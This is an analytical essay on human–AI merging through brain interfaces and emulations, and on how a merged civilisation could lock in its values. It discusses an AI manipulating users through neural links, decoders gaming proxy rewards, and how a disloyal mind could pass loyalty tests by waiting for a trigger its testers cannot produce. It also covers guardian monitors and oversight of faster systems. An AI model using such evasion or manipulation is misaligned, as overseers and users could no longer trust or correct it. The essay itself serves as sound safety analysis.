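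The AI might not need to get rid of the person if it could change their mind instead. People have long practice at resisting manipulation by speech, because other people have always tried it on them, but nothing comparable has prepared the brain for an opponent that acts directly on its neurons. niplav adds that brain regions are not isolated from one another, so restricting the AI to a few of them would not necessarily contain it. A link that only reads the brain would prevent this direct manipulation, but the AI would still learn a lot about its user and could exploit that knowledge through an ordinary screen.

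A company could misuse the same channel even if the AI never rebelled. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025) describes a paralysed person whose interface guides a robotic arm smoothly by picking up both conscious intentions and the brain's unconscious preparations to move. That access could also let a system steer the person's choices for someone else's profit, within milliseconds and before the person knew they had chosen. Current systems are far from this and cannot read arbitrary thoughts, but some headbands on sale already both monitor a sleeper's brain waves and play sounds to alter them.

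Bhattacharjee and colleagues want brain interfaces to owe their users the same duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer owes a client. Laws would impose these duties, and a second "guardian" model would help enforce them inside the device. This is a sensible way to deal with a greedy manufacturer, but it is less help against an AI much cleverer than its user, because the guardian must itself be loyal and be clever enough to catch the AI. Building such a guardian is an alignment problem that engineers would have to solve before anyone could safely connect to the AI.

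Even a simple decoder can fail its user without having any plans of its own. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) warns that models that interpret brain signals can optimise a stand-in for what the user wants, pass a narrow safety test and then fail in use. For example, if engineers rewarded a speech decoder for fluent sentences, it might learn to replace an unusual thought with a more common phrase. The user might notice a wrong sentence on a screen, but would find it much harder to catch a wrong suggestion that felt like their own idea.

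Musk's comparison with the brain shows that a cleverer part can serve a simpler one, but the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in the same animals, and neither could leave descendants without the other. niplav also objects that the limbic system and cortex are not a good model for a person joined to a more intelligent system with different goals. Musk's favourite example, sex, is not very reassuring either. He points out that most human sex has no reproductive purpose, so the cortex has learnt to satisfy the drive while avoiding the result for which the drive evolved. An AI built to keep a limbic system happy might similarly find that the easiest method was to stimulate it directly, leaving the person contented and idle.

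A shared body would give the human and the machine a common interest in its survival. But even very old unions can have internal conflicts. In some flowering plants, the mitochondria stop their host from making pollen, because mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through the seed and gain nothing from pollen.

Supporters of merging can reply that niplav's argument treats alignment as all or nothing. The argument mostly assumes an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal, but a real system might have only weak aims of its own and go wrong mainly because it misunderstood people. A closer connection to people could help somewhat with a system like that.

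### Conveying what people want

People are bad at stating their wishes. A man who asks an AI to make his company more profitable could not list everything he would hate it to do. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that an AI with enough data from someone's brain might express that person's desires better than they could. It might also use knowledge they have never put into words. Bashkansky imagines a user in 2030 who almost always wears a thought-reading headband when talking to an AI. When the headband is off, the AI seems like a superpowered alien that tries hard to help but is unsure what its user wants and fears making them angry.

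Researchers could use brain data to align AI in several ways. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* proposes labelling a large collection of brain recordings with the values or traits that go with each state, so that a model could learn to recognise them. The workshop also suggested using interfaces to study how the brain produces moral emotions. niplav describes a system that presents people with possible outcomes, reads how desirable each one seems to them, and looks for ways to bring about the best. People might also follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and object when it went wrong.

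However, a brain contains many wishes that its owner rejects. Someone on a diet may respond strongly to a chocolate cake and still order the salad, but an AI that followed the brain signal would bring the cake. niplav doubts that the brain stores its ultimate values separately from its habits and its means to other ends, in a form that an AI could read directly.

Slow communication can help people work out which of their wishes they mean. In the 2024 interview, Musk concedes that compressing a complicated thought into a few words may be healthy, because it forces the speaker to find what matters most. In Bashkansky's picture of 2027, a headband sends the wearer's thoughts to an AI agent every ten seconds. While making coffee, the wearer briefly thinks about what to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day, and the AI starts updating a chart for the meeting. This is convenient for a chart,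 but someone who briefly imagines sending a furious letter to their sister would want a chance to reconsider before the AI sent it. A system could ask for confirmation before acting on anything important, though this would make it slower.

Better information about people's wishes would also not make an AI care about those people, just as a con artist can understand a victim's hopes perfectly without caring about the victim. The information would be useful to developers who already had a reliable way of training an AI to act on it, and they could collect it from volunteers wearing sensors that only read brain activity. This is a good reason to study brains for alignment research, but the rest of humanity could benefit from that research without merging with machines.

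### Judging a faster system

To stay in charge of the union, the human has to be able to judge what the machine part proposes. Musk says that for an AI communicating at terabits a second, listening to a person would be "like talking to a tree". In the same interview, he guesses that Neuralink might reach a megabit a second in about five years, which is far faster than any interface has achieved. An AI sending a terabit a second would still be a million times faster than the person.

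People may be held back more by the time they need to think than by the speed of the link. Suppose someone takes a minute to read a proposal and nine minutes to decide whether it is wise. A perfect interface would save only the minute of reading. In the nine minutes the person still needed to judge one proposal, an AI that produced one every second would produce 540.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, puts this limit into a simple model. Let Φ be the brain's own capacity to process information, and let F be the flow of information that it has to handle when it works with the machine. The person's capacity to give real consent is g(Φ, F), which increases with both quantities. But the brain cannot handle a flow greater than its own capacity, so F ≤ Φ, and therefore

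g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ).

The right-hand side contains nothing about the machine. However powerful it becomes, the person can consent to no more than their brain can follow.

This result depends heavily on Kitamura's assumption that the processing that makes consent valid must happen in the brain. Someone who regards the machine as part of the person could reject that assumption and allow some of the processing to happen in the machine. They would then need to know that the machine's goals matched the person's, which is what the consent was supposed to ensure. Kitamura's solution is to enlarge the brain with tissue grown from stem cells, although in the model, adding more tissue increases the risk to the person's identity.

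A slow mind can safely supervise a fast one on some tasks, because checking work is often easier than doing it. A patient can tell that a treatment has cured her without being able to design it, and a short computer program can check a proof that no human could have found. Checking works less well when results take decades to appear or people disagree about what counts as success, as with a plan for governing a planet. The AI could summarise such a plan, but then the person would depend on the system they were supposed to be judging.

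niplav considers giving people a narrower job. An AI could handle short-term tasks while humans with interfaces did the long-term planning, since that is where dangerous aims would do the most harm. The human planners would have fewer decisions to judge. But they would also slow the system down, and the pressure to compete would favour rivals that let the AI plan for itself.

*Position* argues that alignment should be a property of the human–AI pair, with each side constraining the other. It proposes measuring how often people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under comparable conditions. If they never differ, the person may be habitually handing over judgement without reflection, which the paper calls cognitive surrender. This could be a useful warning, although the AI might also have been right every time. The proposal works best while each side can still catch the other's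 errors. As AI improves, the person's ability to constrain it is the part most likely to fail.

Any advantage from a faster link would also be temporary. If an interface made people a thousand times better at supervising AI, ten doublings of the AI's abilities would cancel the gain. niplav considers this the main reason not to rely on interfaces, which speed up what people already do with a keyboard but don't offer a new way to make AI safe.

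### Arriving in time, and together

Musk told Wait But Why that superintelligent AI should not get too far ahead of the interfaces needed for merging. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* reported in 2017 that he expected healthy people to be getting implants within eight to ten years, and said this would not happen. That period ends in 2027. Implants are still experimental devices for patients, while capable AI has already arrived.

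Conduit hopes to go faster by avoiding surgery, which would let it collect far more data. Bashkansky reports that the accuracy of its models rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of recordings, so each equal improvement requires more data than the last. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours brings a certain improvement, the next improvement of the same size takes 90,000 more hours.

Governments and companies could give interfaces time to catch up by slowing AI down. Bashkansky says that how superhuman the world looks in 2035 will depend on how superhuman society chooses to make its AIs. But a slowdown would also give researchers more time for every other approach to alignment, and niplav thinks some of those are more promising, especially studying what happens inside neural networks. Interfaces would also help people trying to make AI more powerful, unless the interfaces' makers somehow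 reserved them for safety work. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, accepts that enhancing people's minds could help if done on a large scale before human-level AI, but doubts that the available methods will achieve much by then.

Even if the interfaces arrived in time and a billion people used them, companies and armies could still run AI systems with no human part, and merged people would have to restrain those systems or defend themselves against them. Wait But Why argues for optimism on the grounds that if everyone is Superman, no single Superman can easily do great harm. This works when a crowd can stop an attacker, but not if one attack can do irreparable damage, as the release of an engineered disease might. If each of a billion merged people had a one in a billion chance each year of attempting such an attack, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be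 about 63 per cent.

*We have to Upgrade* argues that people need to become superintelligent, but it admits this problem. It warns that awful people could go on doing awful things with much more leverage, and it opposes making humans more powerful unless they also become wiser. A fast link or a larger memory would not obviously make anyone wiser. Altman's reasoning about two species also applies to two nations whose people have merged with AI. If both want territory that only one can have, each will have a powerful AI to help take it.

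Connecting people's brains to one another might reduce some of these conflicts. The 2023 workshop considered letting AI researchers share the meaning and context of an idea directly, to help them cooperate. If two rival leaders could inspect each other's intentions, neither could bluff, and they might avoid a war caused by mistrust. But they could still fight over a real conflict of interest, and leaders with something to hide would be the least likely to agree to an inspection.

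Power could remain concentrated even if billions of people had implants. If one company wrote the software for all the implants, whoever controlled the updates could influence every owner at once. Preventing a monopoly, as Musk hopes to do, would therefore require many independent makers, or implants whose owners can refuse updates.

### Emulations before other AI

An emulation of a human brain has no separate AI attached to it, so it avoids the conflict between a person and a machine. Its aims would come from the person whose brain it copied. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument that emulations would be a safer route to human-level AI, partly because they should inherit human values. They would only need to be safer than the alternatives, not perfectly safe.

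Developers could make a safe outcome more likely by choosing carefully whose brain to copy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Eth's 2017 suggestion that emulation is probably the best path to safe AI, especially if the people emulated are unusually moral. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) urges great care in picking the first person, because the emulation would start with that person's memories, personality and values. Emulated researchers could then work on aligning other kinds of AI. A thousand of them, each running a hundred times faster than a living brain, would do 100,000 years of work in a calendar year.

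Human values have drawbacks, since people can also be aggressive and hungry for power. Someone who has behaved well for fifty years has usually lived among friends and equals, under laws. According to the literature review, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are concerned that an emulation with a very different environment and abilities might not behave as morally as the original did. Interviewing the living person could not fully test whether this would happen.

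A mistake in choosing that person would be much worse if she were then copied. In a committee of a thousand different people, the honest members can restrain the few who turn out to be corrupt, but a thousand copies of one person would tend to share the same weaknesses. If power had a 5 per cent chance of corrupting her, it would have close to a 5 per cent chance of corrupting nearly all the copies together.

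Speed would make supervision harder. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation left alone for two days would have the equivalent of more than five years to think, and could make and revise plans before its supervisors returned. Its supervisors could run it more slowly, but they would lose much of the benefit and might fall behind a less cautious rival.

Owners would also want to edit their emulations to make them work harder or complain less. Each edit would make the emulation less like the person whose good character was the reason for trusting it. An edit that removed tiredness might also remove patience or pity, because nobody knows how to separate these traits in the brain, and the damage might not show until the emulation faced an unusual choice.

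Research on brain emulation might produce something dangerous before it produced an emulation. Shulman points out that understanding part of the brain, such as the algorithms used by small columns of cells in the cortex, could be enough to build a powerful AI inspired by neuroscience. Such a system could learn as the brain does but lack the affection, shame and fear that keep most people from doing terrible things. The literature review describes some support for brain-like designs, on the grounds that people know a lot about human drives and could anticipate the dangers. But it also reports the worry that an AI only loosely based on the brain might be even less safe than an emulation, because it might lack the safeguards of an exact copy.

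*Biological superintelligence* proposes emulations, brain implants and coarser brain-like programs together as a solution to AI safety. All three resemble the human brain in structure, but the case for trusting an emulation depends on copying a whole person, including their motives. That case doesn't apply to a coarse program that resembles human brains only in general.

It is too late for the strict version of the plan, because highly capable AI already exists and emulations do not. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* mentions a workshop that rated emulation as potentially neuroscience's most valuable contribution to AI safety, and also the least feasible. Emulations could still be built before AI becomes much stronger than it is now. Shulman considers this relatively promising to try with early human-level AI, which could do much of the research. Its developers would need to trust that AI, at least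 well enough to check its work on the emulations they hoped would keep later systems safe.

### Correcting a merged mind

When an ordinary AI behaves badly, its developers retrain it. They can delete a failed version, copy a good one and test it thousands of times while deceiving it about the situation. If the AI is an emulation or a large part of somebody's mind, the same methods may do serious wrong to a person.

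Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate this with an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company builds her in the 2080s from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and runs millions of years of simulated brain activity to get her to think coherently. To test her loyalty, engineers make her believe she has escaped and offer her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They make her feel fear or anxiety whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. They also give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. At one stage alone, she goes through about ten million years of subjective experience in just under two years of real time.

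If Emma is conscious, most people would call this monstrous. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, including deception, brainwashing, constant surveillance, confinement and the destruction of many earlier Emmas. The company could plead self-defence, since an unaligned Emma might threaten humanity. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the deleted versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the company knowingly created the danger. They want developers to delay making such beings until someone has worked out how to treat them properly, though they do not conclude that ethical alignment is impossible.

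Some of these wrongs would be easier to avoid in a merger. An adult who volunteered for uploading would already have had a life of her own, so nobody would be creating a person merely to use her. The company could pay her, let her rest and promise never to delete her. Others would be harder to avoid, because engineers who want to know how a mind behaves when it thinks nobody is watching must mislead it about whether they are watching or leave it uncertain.

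A hybrid raises similar problems. Suppose a woman has shared her thinking with an implanted AI for forty years, and inspectors discover that a fault in the AI has gradually made her more willing to deceive people. They could restore the version from forty years ago, but that might take away her memories of her children growing up, along with skills and opinions she regards as her own. She may also see nothing wrong with how she thinks now.

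Asking for her consent would not settle the matter. If the AI has influenced her judgement, her refusal may be a result of the fault the engineers want to correct. If they first change her so that she agrees, her agreement is worth very little. Bradley and Saad make the same objection to any consent Emma might give after the company has deceived and brainwashed her.

Before getting the implant, she could have agreed to let independent inspectors correct certain faults later, as some psychiatric patients agree in advance to treatment they may refuse when they are ill. That would be fairer than changing her without warning. It would work best for faults that can be described beforehand, such as a tendency to seizures. A faulty change in her values is much harder to specify, because people also change their values by learning, falling in love or growing old, and an inspector might not be able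 to tell whether a change came from a fault or from ordinary experience.

Societies usually deal with dangerous people by limiting what they can do, without rewriting their minds. Courts can take away a driver's licence or send someone to prison, and constitutions limit the power of people who have done nothing wrong. A merged society could similarly restrict how fast its members' minds ran, how many copies they made and how much machinery each controlled. These limits would respect people more than editing their values, but would work only if someone could enforce them on minds far more capable than any human criminal's.

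## How a merged civilisation could lock in its values

A government that could enforce permanent limits on merged minds could probably make its other rules permanent too. No ruler has had that power, though many have wanted it. Long-lived machines would remove several of the obstacles that stopped them, and a merger would remove some that AI alone would not.

### Why values have drifted so far

Death is the most obvious obstacle to locking in values. The writer Holden Karnofsky notes in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) that rulers can pass power to children or allies, but a lot changes in each handover, and a long period contains many. Bryan Caplan recalls in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Democracies change more gradually,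 as young voters with different opinions replace old ones.

How much ageing matters is unclear. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing. If so, most dictators lose power for other reasons.

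Records also preserve too little of what people valued. Millions still try to live by the Bible, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought of embryo editing.

Rivals have ended many regimes by force. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Rivals can also change a society just by being visible. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

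New technology changes values as well. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.

Long-lived machines would weaken most of these causes of change. Digital minds need not age, and a stored mind can answer questions that a text cannot. If the inhabitants of a territory had filled it and never died, no new generation would replace them. New technology would stop disrupting society once there was little left to invent. Rivalry would be harder to end, because governments of digital people could still attack one another, and Karnofsky considers it the cause that technology is least likely to remove.

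### Storing a goal and copying it

Finnveden and colleagues argue that people with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep almost any set of values in force for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They do not argue that anyone will choose to do this. The founders of such a regime would have to store their goal in detail, protect it from copying errors, build institutions that kept pursuing it, and prevent revolt.

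A written goal such as "preserve democracy" would not be enough, because it does not specify what to do if a citizen can make a million copies of herself the night before an election. Hanson thinks that giving each emulation one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by the speed of each mind might be feasible. Founders who had never considered the problem could not have put either voting rule in their charter. But they could store a mind that understood what they wanted, such as an emulation of one of them or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them. When a new case came up, officials would start a fresh copy and ask it. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

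The stored mind must also stay the same, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy has a probability p of failing between one inspection and the next, and the failures are independent. A majority of three copies fails if exactly two fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The probability is therefore

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 0.01, this comes to about 0.0003, so two extra copies make failure more than thirty times less likely. If inspectors visit once a year and restore any damaged copy to match the majority, the risks over longer periods are as follows.

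| Copies | Majority fails in a given year | Within 1,000 years | Within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.03% | 29% |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | Under 1 in a million | 0.04% |

Three copies of a mind are too few to preserve it for a million years, but eleven are enough, and a civilisation that runs billions of minds could easily store that many. Error-correcting codes can give the same protection with much less duplication.

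Errors can occur while a computer is calculating as well as in the data it stores. To prevent these from building up, the computer can do each part of a calculation several times on different hardware and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed per operation grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations, so a calculation of a billion operations needs 50% more hardware per operation than one of a million.

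Copies of the mind have to be far apart so that no single meteorite can destroy them all. A shared design flaw would still be a danger, as it is with a starship's parts. If such a flaw had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy in the same way, it would probably do so within 7,000 years, however many copies there were.

### Keeping the institution loyal

A perfectly stored mind still has to learn about the world to act in it, and learning may change what it wants. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's values may be too. Error correction does not prevent learning from changing values, because a mind may reach a new opinion even when every computation is correct.

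Finnveden and colleagues propose limiting how much any powerful mind learns before a more trusted one checks it. If an AI spent years designing a reactor, copies that had spent far less time on the project would have to approve each new design, and officials would reset the designer to an earlier, well-tested state as often as the work allowed. For an important decision, officials would start many copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue. If the verdict depended on which argument a copy heard first, officials would know that something had gone wrong.

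Loyalty tests would add another check. Testers could put a copy of a mind through thousands of staged crises and inspect its internal workings for signs of deceit. A disloyal mind might still pass by waiting for a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever a mind receives a kind of input that nobody has tested.

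It is hard to tell whether a mind has drifted or only learnt something. If the founders of a strict religious colony stored their prophet's mind, a copy of him might read history for a year and begin to doubt the doctrine. A fresh copy would probably call him corrupt, and he might reply that the prophet would have reached the same conclusion with more time. An institution that feared change could side with the fresh copy and ban the history books, then philosophy, and eventually new technology. A society that stood still might last for millions of years on Earth, but complex life here will probably die out within one to two billion years, and the society could not leave if it had stopped inventing too early.

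Misinterpretation is a greater threat than copying errors. Voting removes random mistakes, but if a judge misunderstands a rule, a thousand copies of that judge will probably misunderstand it in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their arguments do not rule out every source of drift. They also assume that people will learn to align AI reliably, which developers have not yet done. Even so, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside interference from aliens.

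Hanson is much more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software is also immortal, yet it consistently rots. These examples show that immortality alone does not keep values fixed, but few firms or programmers have tried the methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe for doing so.

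Values might also become fixed without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how a population's norms change when people use AI frequently, and they warn of lock-in if the AI's alignment does not adapt as the norms change. If billions of people took advice from systems that still reflected the morals of the year they were released, those morals could outlast people's original reasons for holding them.

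### Preventing revolt

Coups usually succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. An institution that used aligned AI for its army, police and power stations would not need anyone's cooperation, so neither a coup nor a general strike could bring it down. Finnveden and colleagues apply this argument to an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might also have to suppress ideas, but only if its own AI could be led astray by them.

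At the extreme, a merged civilisation could assign an AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, eight graphics processors, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world economy produces. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 6 per cent of world output, which a determined tyranny could afford. In the past, the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and three-hundredfold per decade.

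Hanson replies in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (Overcoming Bias) that rebels could talk indirectly, in ways that shallow mind-reading would miss, and that lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers might help them. The point about enforcers applies much more to emulated humans than to AI that its makers have successfully aligned.

Natural disasters would seldom threaten such a regime. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that one destroys humanity or permanently ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one every million years. The worst asteroid strikes and eruptions do most of their damage by filling the sky with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants. Machines running on nuclear power could survive this because they would need neither.

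### What a merger adds

AI alone could enforce a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, but a ruler who merged with machines could remain in charge. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime would have no succession to manage. But people usually want things for themselves, so each copy might want to be the one giving the orders.

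*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how rulers could find more obedient minds. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. Its builders would test an emulation exhaustively, inspect its software and save it in a loyal state. They could then make billions of copies to staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with as many as one officer for every other resident. They would delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one from the saved state, so none would live long enough for its loyalty to change.

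Some people might agree to live like this. Anyone who shares Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Shulman also suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies of her carried on her projects.

Competition could produce superorganisms even if no ruler wanted them. An employer could save a worker at her most alert, copy her for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. Superorganisms would also be dangerous in war. In his example, a country can destroy its enemy by striking first but will lose 90 per cent of its inhabitants in the retaliation. Ordinary people would find this appalling, but a superorganism could replace its lost members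 with new copies and might consider the attack worthwhile.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. The members of a team share more values than those of a nation, because the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances. Copies that learnt different jobs would diverge, and there may be no way to merge what they had learnt into one mind. Constantly replacing them with one standard version would make them less inventive. Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could achieve most of the same cooperation more easily. This is a good reason to doubt that one mind would run a whole economy, but it applies less to a police force, because a tyrant would gladly give up some inventiveness for loyalty.

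Uploading also makes it possible to edit people's motives. MacAskill expects that digital people will be able to choose their own beliefs and desires precisely. A zealot might make himself incapable of doubting his religion, and communities might pressure their members to adopt an unshakeable horror of the views they condemn. Some edits would protect themselves, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep having that wish. A government that controlled the uploading clinics could require an edit before uploading anyone. A dying woman might accept permanent loyalty to the founders' charter in return for another thousand years of life. She would then sincerely approve of the agreement, so her rulers would not need to watch her.

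The people who entered first might never make way for anyone else. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, a population of immortals might keep the morals of its founding generation. Those founders might also be unrepresentative of humanity. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of about 1,000 people. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

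But minds may not stay capable for that long. Hanson expects emulations to become inflexible with experience and retire within a few centuries of their own time. At a thousand times human speed, three centuries pass in less than four months. Younger emulations would then take over, but if they were fresh copies of the same 1,000 people, the population would still come from the same founders.

### Lock-in escape velocity

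Whether a regime lasts forever could be decided well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to develop ways of holding it for another twenty, and use the twenty to secure another forty. If each period is long enough to prepare a longer one, they have reached what he calls lock-in escape velocity.

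If a regime's future is divided into periods that start at ten years and double in length each time, the regime must survive 17 of them to last a million years. With a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, it has only about a 42 per cent chance of surviving all 17. But if the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves each period, the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. Its leaders therefore have to keep reducing the risk per period, even though each period is twice as long as the last.

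MacAskill gives several reasons why leaders would try to lock in their values. People who expect to live indefinitely have selfish reasons to hold on to power. Rapid technological change would frighten governments into building surveillance systems, which they could later use to keep themselves in office. A group that declined to entrench its own values would also risk a worse group entrenching theirs. He thinks values could also be locked in without a dictatorship. If the United States became dominant and built AI institutions on its constitution, the liberal values of its eighteenth-century founders might last for an extremely long time.

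Lock-in also becomes more likely over time, because an open society can become closed much more easily than a locked-in one can become open. Karnofsky observes that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, and that a few years under rulers who want it could be enough to lock the society in indefinitely. If an open society had a 1 per cent chance of closing each century, the chance that it would still be open after 50,000 years would be less than 1 per cent. But the risk of closing need not stay constant, since people who understood the danger could work to reduce it.

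In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan estimated the probability of the worst case. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand, but admitted that this involved guesswork.

### How distance preserves early differences

Space settlement could lock in a distribution of values even if nobody ruled everyone. MacAskill considers the possibility that a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever held each system first could keep it indefinitely. If systems belonged to whoever reached them first, the most powerful groups at the time of the first launches would own nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. The first launches could come early, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send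 small, fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach.

Distance also protects settlers from anyone who might want to change them. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky describes a virtual world that returns to an earlier state whenever someone is about to replace its leader, so nobody inside could ever change the government. Outsiders could break into the computer or destroy it, but they might be many light-years away and have no reason to make the trip.

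Because space is expanding, light that sets out from far enough away will never arrive, so contact across the largest distances eventually becomes impossible. The physicist Jay Olson, in *Capturing the cosmos*, estimates that if people sent out very fast probes, settlers in seven out of every eight galaxies the probes reached could not send even one message back to the Milky Way. Each group of galaxies would keep whatever values its settlers brought or developed. This assumes that the expansion continues. Scientific American notes that dark matter and dark energy make up 95 per cent of the universe, and that nobody knows how their effects may change, so the expansion might even reverse.

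People who changed their minds after launching a probe could sometimes still change its instructions. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take five million years to get there. A radio message could leave two million years after the probe and still arrive first. But this would work only if the probe were built to accept new instructions, and people determined to spread their own values would have good reason to build one that did not. Olson expects the groups drawn to launching probes to be certain of their beliefs and to expel anyone who doubts them.

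Distance would also make it harder to keep the colonies alike. Finnveden and colleagues prefer a central authority to interpret the goal, because separate interpreters might come to disagree. But a colony on the far side of the galaxy could wait 200,000 years for an answer, so each colony would need its own copy of the goal and of the minds that interpret it. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if a colony around each had only a one in a million chance of drifting from the goal, about 100,000 would drift. This hardly matters to the other colonies if defence is easy, because they keep their own territory and values, but if conquest is easy, a single aggressive colony could spread across the galaxy.

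Even total control of everything that came from Earth might not last forever. Hanson expects competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and models that Finnveden and colleagues cite put the first sighting of such a civilisation billions of years away. Aliens are therefore a poor reason to expect change within the next few million years.

### When competition would undo lock-in

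Forecasts of lock-in and selection seem to conflict, but both can be correct under different conditions. Values persist if something suppresses competition. Otherwise, values that slow their holders' growth erode. If a growth advantage of 0.1 percentage points a year can eventually displace almost every hybrid, it should also be able to displace those values.

Karnofsky describes three possible long-run futures that fit this account. If governments no longer have to fear attack, they can lock in whatever features of society they choose. If military competition continues, the most productive and aggressive beings will probably fill most of the galaxy, and may do little except pursue resources. Third, the world could stay open and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two outcomes.

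In the competitive future, the values that become common may also last for a very long time, but nobody will have chosen them. Shulman cites Hanson's warning that rival colonisers could evolve to use nearly everything they find to colonise faster. Superorganisms might be common in such a future because their members are loyal and productive, but their aims would have to help them grow.

Some values would barely hinder a lineage in competition with others. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems might become equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals. A lineage that loved gardens could claim territory as fast as any other, and plant the gardens once all the territory had owners. A lineage that insisted on taking living people to every star would expand more slowly, because it could not put off acting on that value.

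In Olson's example, one group sends probes at 50 per cent of the speed of light and a rival sends some at 51 per cent. The rival's probes reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years earlier, even if they launch a thousand years later. Launching first therefore does not secure a group's lead unless it can also prevent later launches, which gives it a motive to control or even destroy everyone it leaves behind. Once every star system has an owner and attack is no longer worthwhile, the race ends and selection between territories nearly stops, so the winners' values could last as long as the stars.

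A ruler who had defeated every external rival would still have to suppress selection at home for as long as the regime lasted. If some machines copied themselves slightly faster than the rest, or some citizens edited themselves to want more descendants, those kinds would become more common. Exact copying and frequent resets reduce the variation that selection needs, and control over hardware limits how many copies anyone can make.

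### Wanting to change, and protecting rights

Long-lived minds might not want their values fixed, since many people are glad to have changed their opinions. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later change. They also consider that people who thought for long enough might reach similar conclusions wherever they started, in which case only societies that refused to think would stay different.

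These possibilities make lock-in less likely but do not rule it out. One determined group with enough power could lock in its values, and its members could remove their own wish to reconsider them. Rulers might also keep the power to change everything and never use it. MacAskill counts this as a central case of lock-in, because the result is the same for everyone else. He adds that a dictator who never has to justify his views to opponents has little reason to improve them.

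Some things may be worth making permanent. Programmers could build a virtual world in which it was physically impossible to hit anyone, or in which no dictator could take control. Shulman suggests that copied police could enforce a liberal constitution as effectively as they could enforce a tyranny. They could also enforce treaties between countries that distrusted each other. Each country would contribute copies of its own trusted minds to joint inspection teams, and the inspectors would be reset often so that they couldn't take secrets home.

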